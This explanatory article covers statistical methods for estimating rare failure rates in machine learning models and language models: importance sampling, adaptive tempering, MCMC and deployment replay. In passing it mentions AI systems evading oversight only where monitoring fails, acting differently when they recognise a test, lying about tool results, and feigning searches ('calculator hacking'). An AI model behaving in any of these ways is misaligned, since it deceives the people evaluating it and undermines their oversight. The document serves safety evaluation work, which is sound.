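# Estimating rare failure probabilities in machine learning models with adaptive tempering and bridge sampling

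## Failure probabilities and the limits of plain sampling

Adaptive tempering with bridge sampling is a simulation technique for estimating how often a system fails when failures are too rare to count. It starts from ordinary cases, moves them toward failure through a series of intermediate distributions, and multiplies estimates of how much probability remains at each step. Evaluators can apply it to a driving system in a simulator or to a language model, provided they can describe ordinary use and score how close a case comes to failing.

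Most of the techniques involved are older than modern machine learning. Physicists and chemists used them to compute free energies of molecules, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to text. Structural engineers had a similar problem with buildings and bridges that should almost never fail in an earthquake. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes Siu-Kui Au and James Beck's solution, which reaches failure through a series of milder thresholds. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced the combination of adaptive tempering and bridge sampling to estimate failure rates for simulated vehicles and rockets.

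Small failure probabilities matter because deployed models are used so many times. A model that fails on average once in a million uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses, and a 95% chance in three million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that with more than a billion people running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Developers test on far fewer cases than users supply, so a failure that nobody saw in testing can occur regularly after release. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives another reason: an AI system trying to evade oversight might misbehave only in the rare situations where oversight is going to fail, which a small benchmark would not contain.

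### The quantity to estimate

Write x for a single case. The base distribution, with density p₀(x), describes how often each case arises in the use that the evaluator cares about. The failure score g(x) is a number that rises as a case gets closer to failure, and the failure threshold c is the score at which a case starts to count as one. The failure probability is then

p = P(g(x) ≥ c) = ∫ 1{g(x) ≥ c} p₀(x) dx,

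where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For text, which is discrete, a sum replaces the integral. Sinha and colleagues use the opposite sign, with low scores for dangerous cases, but the quantity is the same.

The calculations throughout use one simple example. Suppose x follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, with density p₀(x) = e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0, and the score is g(x) = x. The probability of a score of at least t is then e⁻ᵗ. With the threshold at c = 13.8155, the failure probability is e^(−13.8155) ≈ 10⁻⁶. We can calculate this probability without simulation and compare any estimate with it.

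A language model's input and output can both be random, and the meaning of p depends on which one x describes. In Wu and Hilton (2025), x is an input drawn from a distribution over prompts, and the model responds deterministically with its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Yang and colleagues instead fix the prompt and let x be the model's output, which varies because the model draws each token at random. The density p₀(x) is then the product of the token probabilities along the output. Dorman and colleagues also work with completions of a fixed prompt.

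In real use, both the prompt and the completion vary, and a failure rate averaged over both can hide how failures are distributed across prompts. An overall rate of one in a million might mean that every prompt fails once per million completions, or that one prompt in a million fails every time. Drawing millions of completions from a handful of prompts would measure the failure rate well in the first case, but in the second it would almost certainly miss the prompts that always fail.

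Estimating p is also a different task from finding a failure. Red-teamers, who search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can show that a failure exists, but Yang and colleagues note that they cannot learn how frequent it is from one successful attack. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that anyone can construct a crash in an open driving environment, so the informative quantity is the crash rate.

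### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling draws N independent cases from the base distribution and reports the fraction that fail. Its error follows from a short calculation. Let I be 1 when a case fails and 0 when it does not. The mean of I is p. Because I² = I, the mean of I² is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent cases divides the variance by N. Dividing again by p² gives the relative variance,

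(1 − p)/(pN),

and its square root is the relative error, the typical size of the mistake as a fraction of p.

Estimates of p should be judged by their relative error, because an error of 0.001 is small when p is 0.2 but makes the estimate useless when p is 10⁻⁶. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that an estimate of exactly zero, the usual result of plain sampling when p is tiny, should count as a large error even though the absolute difference is very small.

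For a relative error of 10%, the relative variance must be 0.01. With p = 10⁻⁶, that requires N = (1 − p)/(0.01p), or about 10⁸ runs. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the same requirement as N = 1/(pδ²) for a relative error δ. About 100 of those 10⁸ runs would fail, which is roughly the number of failures needed for 10% accuracy at any small p. Some of the racing simulations that Sinha and colleagues ran took up to a minute each. At a minute per run, 10⁸ runs would take a single processor about 190 years.

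With a smaller budget of 100,000 runs of the toy problem, the estimate is zero about 90% of the time. Otherwise at least one run fails and the estimate is 10⁻⁵ or more, at least ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased because these outcomes average to the true probability of 10⁻⁶, but no single estimate can be close to that value.

The error of plain sampling depends only on p and N, not on the number of variables in x or the shape of the failure region, as Beck and Zuev stress. Zuev adds that engineers often use it to check other methods for this reason. None of the faster methods below has this advantage.

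### What a clean test establishes

An evaluator often runs N cases and sees no failures, which still puts an upper bound on the true failure rate p. The chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because −ln 0.05 is about 2.996. The 3/N rule has been used in medicine for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of zero complications.

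The table compares the number of runs needed to bound a failure probability with the number needed to estimate it. The first two counts of clean runs match those in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

| Failure probability p | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound below p | Runs for an estimate of p with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 9,900 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 99,900 |
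| 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 | about 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 10¹¹ |

Public safety benchmarks are near the top of this table. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that observing no failures on that many prompts bounds the harm rate at 0.57%. Kaur also compares a harm rate of 0.001 with one half as large. The same result gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put about 44% on the higher rate. Even 100,000 independent trials without a failure cannot halve the odds on a rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ relative to a rate half as large.

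The calculation also assumes independent draws from the base distribution. Near-duplicate prompts provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. Hostile prompts that researchers wrote by hand also don't represent ordinary use, so the 0.57% applies to prompts like those in the set and does not measure the rate among ordinary users.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is one remedy when failures are rare under the base distribution. It draws x from a proposal with density q(x), in which failures are more common, and gives each draw the weight p₀(x)/q(x). A case that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the base distribution counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing draws, divided by the total number of draws, N. It is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the base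 distribution can.

For the toy problem, the proposal can be an exponential distribution with mean 13.8155 instead of 1. About 37% of draws then fail, and the relative variance is 18.5/N. An accuracy of 10% therefore requires about 1,850 draws, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling.

Most of the remaining error comes from uneven weights. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance, for N draws, into

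(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the fraction of proposal draws that fail and χ² (the chi-square divergence) measures how far the mix of failures under the proposal departs from the mix under the base distribution. In the toy calculation the scarcity term is 1.7 and the unevenness term is 16.8. Making failures more common is therefore only part of the job. The proposal must also produce the various failures in something like their natural proportions.

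The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer, as Beck and Zuev observe. But writing down that density requires dividing by p, which is unknown. Practical proposals are therefore approximations, and a bad one can give a wrong estimate with no visible sign of error. If failures come in two equally likely forms and the proposal almost never produces one of them, most runs will return about half the true probability, with weights that look steady. Long texts are harder still, because an output's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches compound.

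### A tiny probability as a product of moderate ones

The alternative to guessing a good proposal is to estimate the failure probability in stages. Zuev illustrates the idea with coin flips. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, which is too small to estimate practically by repeating the whole experiment. But this probability is the product of twenty factors of one half, and a few hundred flips are enough to estimate each factor.

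The toy problem can also be divided into stages, using six thresholds spaced 2.3026 apart, with the last at 13.8155. One in ten of the cases that pass one threshold also passes the next, so p is 0.1⁶. With n independent draws at each stage, the estimate of each factor has a relative variance of 9/n, and the product of the six has a relative variance of about 54/n. For 10% accuracy, n must be about 5,400, or about 32,000 draws in total. This is many more draws than the well-chosen proposal needed but thousands of times fewer than plain sampling needs, and it doesn't require knowing in advance where the failures are.

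Tempering replaces the hard thresholds with a gradual reweighting. The shortfall d(x) = max(0, c − g(x)) measures how far a case is from failing and is zero for every failure. Tempering multiplies the base density by exp(−βd(x)). At β = 0 the density is unchanged. As β grows, cases far from failure lose weight while failures keep their original weight.

The reweighted density no longer integrates to 1. Its total mass is the normalising constant,

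Z(β) = ∫ p₀(x) exp(−βd(x)) dx,

known in physics as the partition function. At β = 0 the constant is 1. As β increases without limit, everything except the failures disappears and Z(β) falls to p. The failure probability is thus the ratio of the last normalising constant to the first, and a temperature schedule 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K breaks that ratio into manageable pieces:

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_(K−1)) × (fraction of failures at β_K).

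The final factor lets the schedule stop at a finite β, once failures are common enough to estimate their frequency by counting. In the toy problem, β = 1 is already large enough. The tempered density is then flat between 0 and the threshold, Z(1) is 1.48 × 10⁻⁵, and about one case in 15 drawn from that density is a failure. Multiplying Z(1) by this fraction gives the failure probability, 10⁻⁶.

### Sampling without knowing the constant

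Estimating these ratios requires samples from each tempered distribution, which usually cannot be drawn directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead starts from an existing case and repeatedly proposes changes, accepting or rejecting each one by a rule that makes the chain visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. In the simplest version, where a change and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, the acceptance probability is the density of the new case divided by the density of the old one, capped at 1. The unknown constant Z cancels because it appears in both densities.

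Tempering changes how likely the chain is to accept a proposed move. Suppose the chain in the toy problem is at 5 and the proposed value is 6. Under the base distribution, it accepts with probability e⁻¹, about 37%. At β = 1, where the density is flat, it always accepts, so this step toward the threshold is never rejected. For text, Dorman and colleagues propose a move by cutting a completion at some point and having the model write a new ending, then accept or reject the result.

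Successive states of a Markov chain are similar, so a thousand steps give a less precise estimate than a thousand independent draws. A chain can also stay near one kind of failure for its whole run, and the estimate then leaves out the probability of the kinds it never reached.

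## Choosing the input distribution and the failure score

An evaluator has to choose the base distribution p₀ and the failure score g before running any chain. The base distribution and the definition of failure together determine the probability to be estimated, and no later calculation can correct a poor choice of either. How the score ranks the cases that do not fail has no effect on this probability, but it largely determines whether a sampler can reach the failures.

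### The base distribution

Small changes to the base distribution can greatly change a tail probability. In the toy problem, raising the mean of the exponential distribution from 1 to 1.1 raises the failure probability from 10⁻⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. An evaluator can therefore describe typical cases to within 10% and still misestimate the failure probability by a factor of 3.5.

For a simulated vehicle, x is usually a list of simulator parameters, such as road friction, visibility and the behaviour of other drivers. The evaluator writes down the density and can compute it for any x, which makes MCMC straightforward. But the evaluator also has to decide how often heavy rain coincides with a driver who brakes late, and any mistake in that decision carries over into the estimated failure probability.

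Nobody can write down a density for everything that people type into a language model. The simplest workaround is to fix one prompt. Dorman and colleagues had TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, continue an opening about a forest that breaks off partway through the word "rhinoceros". The density of each 100-token completion is then known exactly, but the resulting failure probabilities apply only to that prompt.

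Synthetic prompts cover a wider range of inputs, but they tend to be harder or more hostile than ordinary use, and models can often recognise them as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each transcript they gave it came from a test. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each of six groups of conventional evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test does not measure its failure rate in use.

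### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a base distribution built from real use. The developer takes conversations with an existing model, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count the replies that contain misbehavior. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates with those forecast from the simulated replies.

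The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after the model's release but froze them before looking at the measured rates.

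The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused problems before. In 13 cases where both methods made a forecast and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times and the existing test 7 times.

The simulation did less well against a naive forecast that every rate would match the previous model's. It beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but was no better on average. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

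To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation software and the live product. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' conversations between models would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. This supports using old conversations as a base distribution, at least between similar models. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a new model can do much more than the old one.

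Because outside evaluators don't have access to these logs, the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates are still useful for distinguishing common failures from uncommon ones.

### The rarest rate that replay can resolve

Deployment simulation is a form of plain sampling, so the number of conversations limits how rare a failure it can measure. The 1.3 million conversations are split into separate samples, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used replayed conversations from GPT-5.2. The table applies the earlier formulas to each sample size, counting one reply per conversation.

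| Replies | 95% upper bound if none fail | Rarest rate measurable with 10% error | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 18% |
| 700,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 50% |
| 1.3 million | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 73% |

OpenAI puts the lower limit of its method at 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time, so failures start to appear at this limit, but their rate is not yet measurable.

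Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, this gives a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A failure at that rate would occur 20 times on average, so it would be unlikely to occur fewer than ten times.

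Replay's stored conversations could also define the prompt distribution for a rare-event method, and the sampler would search the model's possible replies to those prompts. This could measure a failure that occurs in one reply per million to ordinary prompts, but it would miss a failure that depends on a kind of prompt missing from the stored conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing future samples toward misbehaviour and correcting for the skew afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the prompts.

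### Why a yes/no outcome is not enough

Many failures have no natural scale because they either happen or do not. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a combination of tool calls and deletes important data.

An evaluator could still set g to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with the threshold at c = 1. Every case that does not fail then has a shortfall of exactly 1, and tempering multiplies all of their densities by the same factor, e^(−β). The normalising constant is

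Z(β) = p + (1 − p)e^(−β).

With p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 13.8, failures make up half of the tempered distribution, but a Markov chain that starts from a non-failing case still has to reach one. When the chain proposes a move from one non-failing case to another, the factor e^(−β) appears in both densities and cancels, so the chain accepts or rejects the move exactly as it would under the base distribution. It therefore finds its first failure only by chance. If its proposals are fresh draws from the base distribution, this takes a million proposals on average, which is no better than plain sampling.

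A graded score has to distinguish between cases that do not fail, as the score in the toy problem does. Moving to a higher score also has to make a failure easier to reach.

Yang and colleagues add that the score should be high for every important kind of failure. If it is also high for some harmless cases, the sampler wastes draws on them. A low score for a real kind of failure is worse, because the sampler moves away from those cases and the estimate omits most of their probability.

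### The ideal score

For a model that writes one token at a time, the probability h that the output will eventually fail, given the text so far, would meet all of these conditions as a score for unfinished text. Suppose an agent fails only if it takes three wrong steps in a row at the start of a task, each with probability 1/100. Then h starts at 10⁻⁶, rises to 10⁻⁴ after the first wrong step and 10⁻² after the second, and reaches 1 after the third. If any of the three steps is correct, h drops to 0.

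Yang and colleagues explain why nobody can simply compute this score. For a text y₁…y_ℓ, it satisfies

h(y₁…y_ℓ) = Σ_u P(u | y₁…y_ℓ) × h(y₁…y_ℓ u),

where the sum runs over every token u that could come next. For a finished output, h is 1 if the output fails and 0 if it does not. Working backwards from there means adding up every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens.

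Before the model has written anything, h is the probability that a whole output will fail, which is p, the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. Computing the ideal score therefore includes solving the original problem. Training another model to approximate h is also difficult, because ordinary outputs contain almost no failures to learn from.

Even a perfect h could not guide a chain that compares complete outputs, because on a finished output h is the same as the yes/no outcome. It could guide a method that builds text piece by piece.

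### Steering with one score and measuring with another

The solution is to steer the sampler with a rougher score and measure failures with the exact definition. Yang and colleagues argue for this separation and use it to train a proposal model. Dorman and colleagues describe it for MCMC, where they call the property being measured the target observable and the quantity that steers the sampler the biasing observable. When the target is expensive to compute, they suggest steering with a cheaper quantity that correlates with it, although their own experiments use the same observable for both. They also expect evaluators to need smooth proxies when the target is zero for almost every output.

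The target estimate remains valid because the evaluator can undo the steering exactly. Let b(x) be the biasing observable. The sampler draws from the density

p_λ(x) = p₀(x) e^(λb(x)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the strength of the bias. Write I(x) for the failure indicator, as before, and E_λ for an average over the biased distribution. Dividing out the extra factor gives

p = Z(λ) × E_λ[e^(−λb(x)) I(x)].

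This formula holds for any property, including one that is true of every case. Setting I(x) = 1 everywhere makes the left side 1, so Z(λ) = 1/E_λ[e^(−λb(x))]. Substituting this removes the unknown constant:

p = E_λ[e^(−λb(x)) I(x)] / E_λ[e^(−λb(x))].

The factor e^(λb(x)) is never zero, so no failure becomes impossible and the identity holds for any b. However, a poor choice of b can make the estimate from a finite sample very inaccurate.

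Suppose an agent destroys data once in a million runs, always with a delete command. The command appears in one run in a thousand, and one in a thousand of the runs containing it destroys data. Let b be 1 if a run contains the command and 0 otherwise, and choose λ so that e^λ = 1,000. Then Z(λ) = 0.999 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.999. About half of the biased runs contain the command, and about one in 2,000 destroys data. Each of these failures has a weight of Z(λ)/1,000, or about 0.002, so the estimate is about 0.0005 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁶, which is correct. With 100,000 independent biased runs, we would expect about 50 failures and a relative error of about 14%.

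Suppose the agent is equally likely to destroy data by overwriting it, without a delete command. The true failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the biased sampler produces overwriting failures only half as often as plain sampling would. A run of 100,000 draws has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is about half the true value, as with the incomplete proposal described earlier.

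Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a proposal model trained to produce the token "connect". They used it to estimate the probabilities of broader events, which also allowed other tokens in place of "connect", and narrower events, which required further tokens alongside it. In both cases, the error grew as the event moved further from the one the proposal was trained on.

### Comparing candidate scores

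Physical systems often have a quantity that can serve as the failure score. For two cars, it could be the smallest gap between them during a run, with the sign reversed so that higher is worse. This score varies smoothly and reaches its maximum at contact. However, it can lead a sampler toward harmless runs, because a car that parks safely beside another also has a small gap. Time to collision takes speed into account, so it would better distinguish parking from a near-crash.

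Episode reward, the total points a simulated agent earns in a run, is convenient because most training environments already compute it. But a slow, careful driver and a fast one who crashes near the end might earn the same low reward, so the runs below a reward threshold may not be the ones the evaluator meant to count as failures.

Formulas that score text can also be unreliable at their extremes. Dorman and colleagues used a readability index that rises with the number of letters per word and words per sentence. Some of the highest-scoring stories contained a character called "Trurururu" and repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the formula treats as one very long word. Reading a few of the sampled failures is a quick way to catch this problem.

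When the failure is the appearance of a particular token, the score can be computed from the model's own probabilities. Yang and colleagues average the target token's log-probability over all positions, whether or not the model chose it, so every output gets a graded score. But this average can rank an output higher even though the model was less likely to produce the token. Suppose the target has probability 0.1 at one position in a ten-token output and 10⁻⁹ at the other nine. The average base-10 logarithm is −8.2. An output with probability 10⁻⁸ at every position scores higher, at −8, although the model was about a million times less likely to produce the token. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm would reverse the order.

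If a classifier defines failure, its mistakes become part of the definition. The evaluator also has to choose which of the classifier's outputs to use as the score. Most classifiers compute the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value, and then convert them to a probability q between 0 and 1. A threshold of q = 0.999 is equivalent to a log-odds threshold of about 6.9, so both define the same failures and the same p.

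The probability and log-odds scales give a sampler very different guidance. Suppose the classifier assigns two harmless texts probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. On the probability scale, their shortfalls differ by about 0.0001, and tempering at β = 1 barely distinguishes them. On the log-odds scale, the shortfalls are 20.7 and 16.1, and tempering at β = 1 favours the second text by a factor of 100. Tempering on the probability scale would need a β of about 46,500 to produce the same preference. At that strength, a chain could hardly ever move from one moderate probability to a lower one, such as from 0.5 to 0.4.

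Yang and colleagues therefore rank texts by log-odds when they test a competing method on their profanity classifier. Methods that use hard score levels depend only on the order of the scores, so switching from probabilities to log-odds affects them only when rounding gives different texts the same probability. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1 for every text with log-odds above about 17.

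## Setting the temperature schedule adaptively

After fixing the base distribution and the score, the evaluator needs a temperature schedule, the increasing values of β that lead from ordinary cases to failures. If consecutive values are too far apart, few samples from one distribution are useful for the next, but if they are too close together, the evaluator spends computation on stages that achieve little. The right spacing depends on how the shortfalls are distributed, which is unknown in advance, so many methods choose each β using the samples drawn at the previous one.

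### The tempered distribution

Dividing the reweighted density by its total mass gives the tempered distribution,

p_β(x) = p₀(x) exp(−βd(x)) / Z(β).

As β grows, the exponential stays at 1 for failures and falls to 0 for every other case. The distribution therefore approaches the base distribution restricted to failures, which is the ideal proposal for importance sampling. At every β, the different kinds of failure keep the same relative proportions as in the base distribution.

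The schedule can stop well before this limit. In the toy problem, the share of failures is close to (β − 1)/β once β is well above 1. It is a third at β = 1.5, 90% at β = 10 and 99% at β = 100. At β = 100, a chain would almost never accept a move from a failure to a case only 0.1 below the threshold, so it would rarely cross from one group of failures to another.

Sinha and colleagues write the same density with a safety score f, where failure means f(x) ≤ γ. Their exponent is β times the negative part of γ − f(x), which is min(0, γ − f(x)). Substituting g = −f and c = −γ turns γ − f(x) into g(x) − c, so the negative part is −max(0, c − g(x)), or −d(x). In their rocket-landing test, f is minus the distance from the centre of the landing pad and γ is −15. After conversion, g is the distance in metres and the rocket fails at 15 metres or more.

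### Choosing the next value of β

Suppose that N samples x₁, …, x_N represent the tempered distribution at β_k. A move to a larger β gives sample x_i the weight exp(−(β − β_k)d(x_i)), the ratio of the new unnormalised density to the old one. The rule that Sinha and colleagues use needs two averages over the samples:

a = (1/N) Σ 1{g(x_i) ≥ c}

b(β) = (1/N) Σ exp(−(β − β_k)d(x_i)).

The first is the fraction of samples that fail. The second is the mean weight, which estimates the ratio Z(β)/Z(β_k). The evaluator also picks two constants, α and s, with 0 < α < s < 1. The procedure is then:

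1. If a is at least s, stop.
2. Otherwise, find the largest β for which b(β) ≥ α and a/b(β) ≤ s.
3. Draw new samples at that β and return to step 1.

The condition b(β) ≥ α limits how much of the remaining mass one step can remove. The other condition prevents the schedule from overshooting. Each failure has weight 1, so failures make up a fraction a/b(β) of the total weight, which is the predicted share of failures at the new β.

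As β rises, b(β) falls continuously from 1 toward a. The solution is therefore the point where b(β) equals the larger of α and a/s. Bisection finds this point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, and thirty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a billion. The search takes very little computation because it uses the known shortfalls of the current samples and requires no new runs of the model.

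The last factor in the estimate is the share of failures at the final β, and its precision depends on s. With N independent samples, its relative variance is (1 − s)/(sN). For s = 1/3 and N = 1,000, this gives a relative standard error of about 4.5%.

The procedure is slightly inefficient with a finite sample. The last step targets a share of exactly s, so the share among the new samples falls just below s about half the time. The procedure then runs another full round of sampling for a tiny increase in β. Using a slightly lower s in step 1 than in step 2 makes this less likely.

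### The number of steps

While the condition b(β) ≥ α determines the step, the mean weight is α and the share of failures grows by a factor of 1/α. It starts at p and has to reach s, so the number of steps K is the smallest whole number for which p/α^K is at least s:

K = ln(s/p) / ln(1/α), rounded up.

For small p this is about ln p / ln α. With α = 0.1 and s = 1/3, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six steps and one of 10⁻⁹ takes nine. Sinha and colleagues prove that K approaches this value when the sample is large and the chains run long enough that their states no longer depend on where they started.

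A smaller α shortens the schedule but makes each step harder. For the toy problem, α = 0.01 gives three steps and α = 0.3 gives eleven. Sinha and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 0.5 and settled on 0.3. Very small values made it hard to train the neural networks that their method uses to reshape the samples. On a synthetic problem with a failure probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, their schedule took at most eleven steps.

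### A guaranteed minimum overlap

The mean weight also limits how different two neighbouring distributions can be. Write w for a sample's weight and E for an average over the current distribution. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted set. As a fraction of N it is

(E[w])² / E[w²].

Every weight w lies between 0 and 1, so w² ≤ w and therefore E[w²] ≤ E[w]. The fraction is then at least E[w], which the rule keeps at or above α.

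A similar argument applies to the overlap coefficient G, which matters for the accuracy of bridge sampling. For two densities q₁ and q₂, it is ∫√(q₁(x)q₂(x)) dx, which equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For neighbouring tempered distributions,

G² = (E[√w])² / E[w].

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number itself, so E[√w] is at least E[w], and G² is at least E[w]. With α = 0.1, both measures are at least 0.1 at every step. For real samples, these bounds hold only to the extent that the samples represent the current distribution.

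### The schedule for the toy problem

The toy problem has an exact normalising constant,

Z(β) = p + (p^β − p)/(1 − β),

so we can compute the schedule for an infinitely large sample. The table uses α = 0.1 and s = 1/3. Each row describes the move from the β in the row above, starting from β = 0.

| Step | New β | Z(β) | Share of failures | Mean weight | Effective sample size | Squared overlap G² |
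|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 10⁻¹ | 0.001% | 0.1 | 95% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 10⁻² | 0.01% | 0.1 | 92% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 0.1 | 83% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 0.1 | 60% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.067 | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 0.1 | 27% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 1.500 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33% | 0.3 | 43% | 0.66 |

Five factors of 0.1, one of 0.3 and a final share of one third multiply to 10⁻⁶, as they should.

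In the early steps, consecutive distributions overlap far more than they need to. In the first step, the smallest possible weight is 0.08, for a case at x = 0, and the mean weight is 0.1. Most of the weights are nearly equal, and normalising the density removes any factor that all the samples share, so the distribution hardly changes. Its mean rises only from 1 to about 1.2. We cannot tell this step from a much harder one by the mean weight alone, since it would also be 0.1 if a tenth of the samples had weight 1 and the rest had weight 0.

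### Rules based on effective sample size

A more common approach controls the unevenness of the weights directly, by taking the largest β that keeps the effective sample size above a target, such as half of N. This rule comes from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that carry a population of samples through a series of distributions by reweighting, copying and moving them. *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026) uses a sampler with this kind of rule as a benchmark for newer methods.

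In the toy problem, a 50% target with the same stopping point gives β = 0.43, 0.70, 0.91, 1.14 and 1.50. This schedule has one step fewer than the mean-weight schedule, and its worst step has an effective sample size of 50% instead of 27%. Its steps are longer at the start, where the distributions change slowly, and shorter near the threshold.

Engineers often state the same rule in terms of the coefficient of variation δ, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The effective sample size is N/(1 + δ²), so δ = 1 corresponds to the 50% target. Catanach and Beck (2018), in *Bayesian Updating and Uncertainty Quantification using Sequential Tempered MCMC*, use bisection to find the step that gives a chosen δ. In *Quasi-Newton Sequential Monte Carlo* (2022), the target controls the chi-square divergence between neighbouring distributions, which equals δ².

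*Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) also uses δ to decide when to stop. The method computes the weights that would reweight the current samples directly to the failure distribution, and stops once their coefficient of variation is below the target. Its smooth density has a different formula, but the criterion is easy to apply here. Under exponential tempering, these weights are 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, so δ² = (1 − a)/a. A target of δ = 1 then means stopping when half the samples fail.

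Some samplers carry their weights from one stage to the next and resample only when the weights become too uneven. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) points out that the effective sample size then measures the mismatch accumulated since the last resampling, which can be much larger than the mismatch between two neighbouring distributions. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* (2013) describes a conditional version that measures only the mismatch from the latest step. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by resampling at every step.

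An effective-sample-size rule can also fail badly when all the samples have the same shortfall. Suppose the score is yes or no and none of the current samples is a failure. All the weights are then equal at any β, so the effective sample size stays at 100% and β can jump to its maximum in one step. The mean-weight rule would keep raising β by 2.3 at a time, dividing the running estimate by ten at each step while no failures appeared. Neither rule gives a usable answer, but the problem is easier to notice with the mean-weight rule.

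### Fixed schedules

An evaluator can also choose the whole schedule before sampling begins. In the toy problem, six equal steps of 0.25 work well, with a lowest effective sample size of 36% of N. But choosing them requires knowing that β should end near 1.5, a value that depends on the units of the score. If the evaluator multiplied every score and the threshold by ten, the same steps would act like steps of 2.5 on the original scale. The first step would go almost directly to the failures, and the effective sample size would fall to about two millionths of N. An adaptive rule would make each β ten times smaller and produce the same distributions as before.

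A fixed schedule makes the amount of computation predictable. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* objects to adaptive schedules because the number of stages is usually unknown until the run has finished. With the mean-weight rule, the number of stages depends on p, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. The evaluator can combine the two approaches by finding a schedule adaptively in a pilot run, then using that schedule with fresh samples in the main run.

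### Hard levels

Splitting methods replace the gradual weighting with a series of score levels L₁ < L₂ < … that ends at c. At each stage the density is p₀(x) for cases that reach the current level and 0 for the rest. Au and Beck's subset simulation works this way, as does adaptive multilevel splitting, which removes the lowest-scoring samples and replaces them with copies of the others. Both can set each level from the current samples, for example at the score that a tenth of them exceed.

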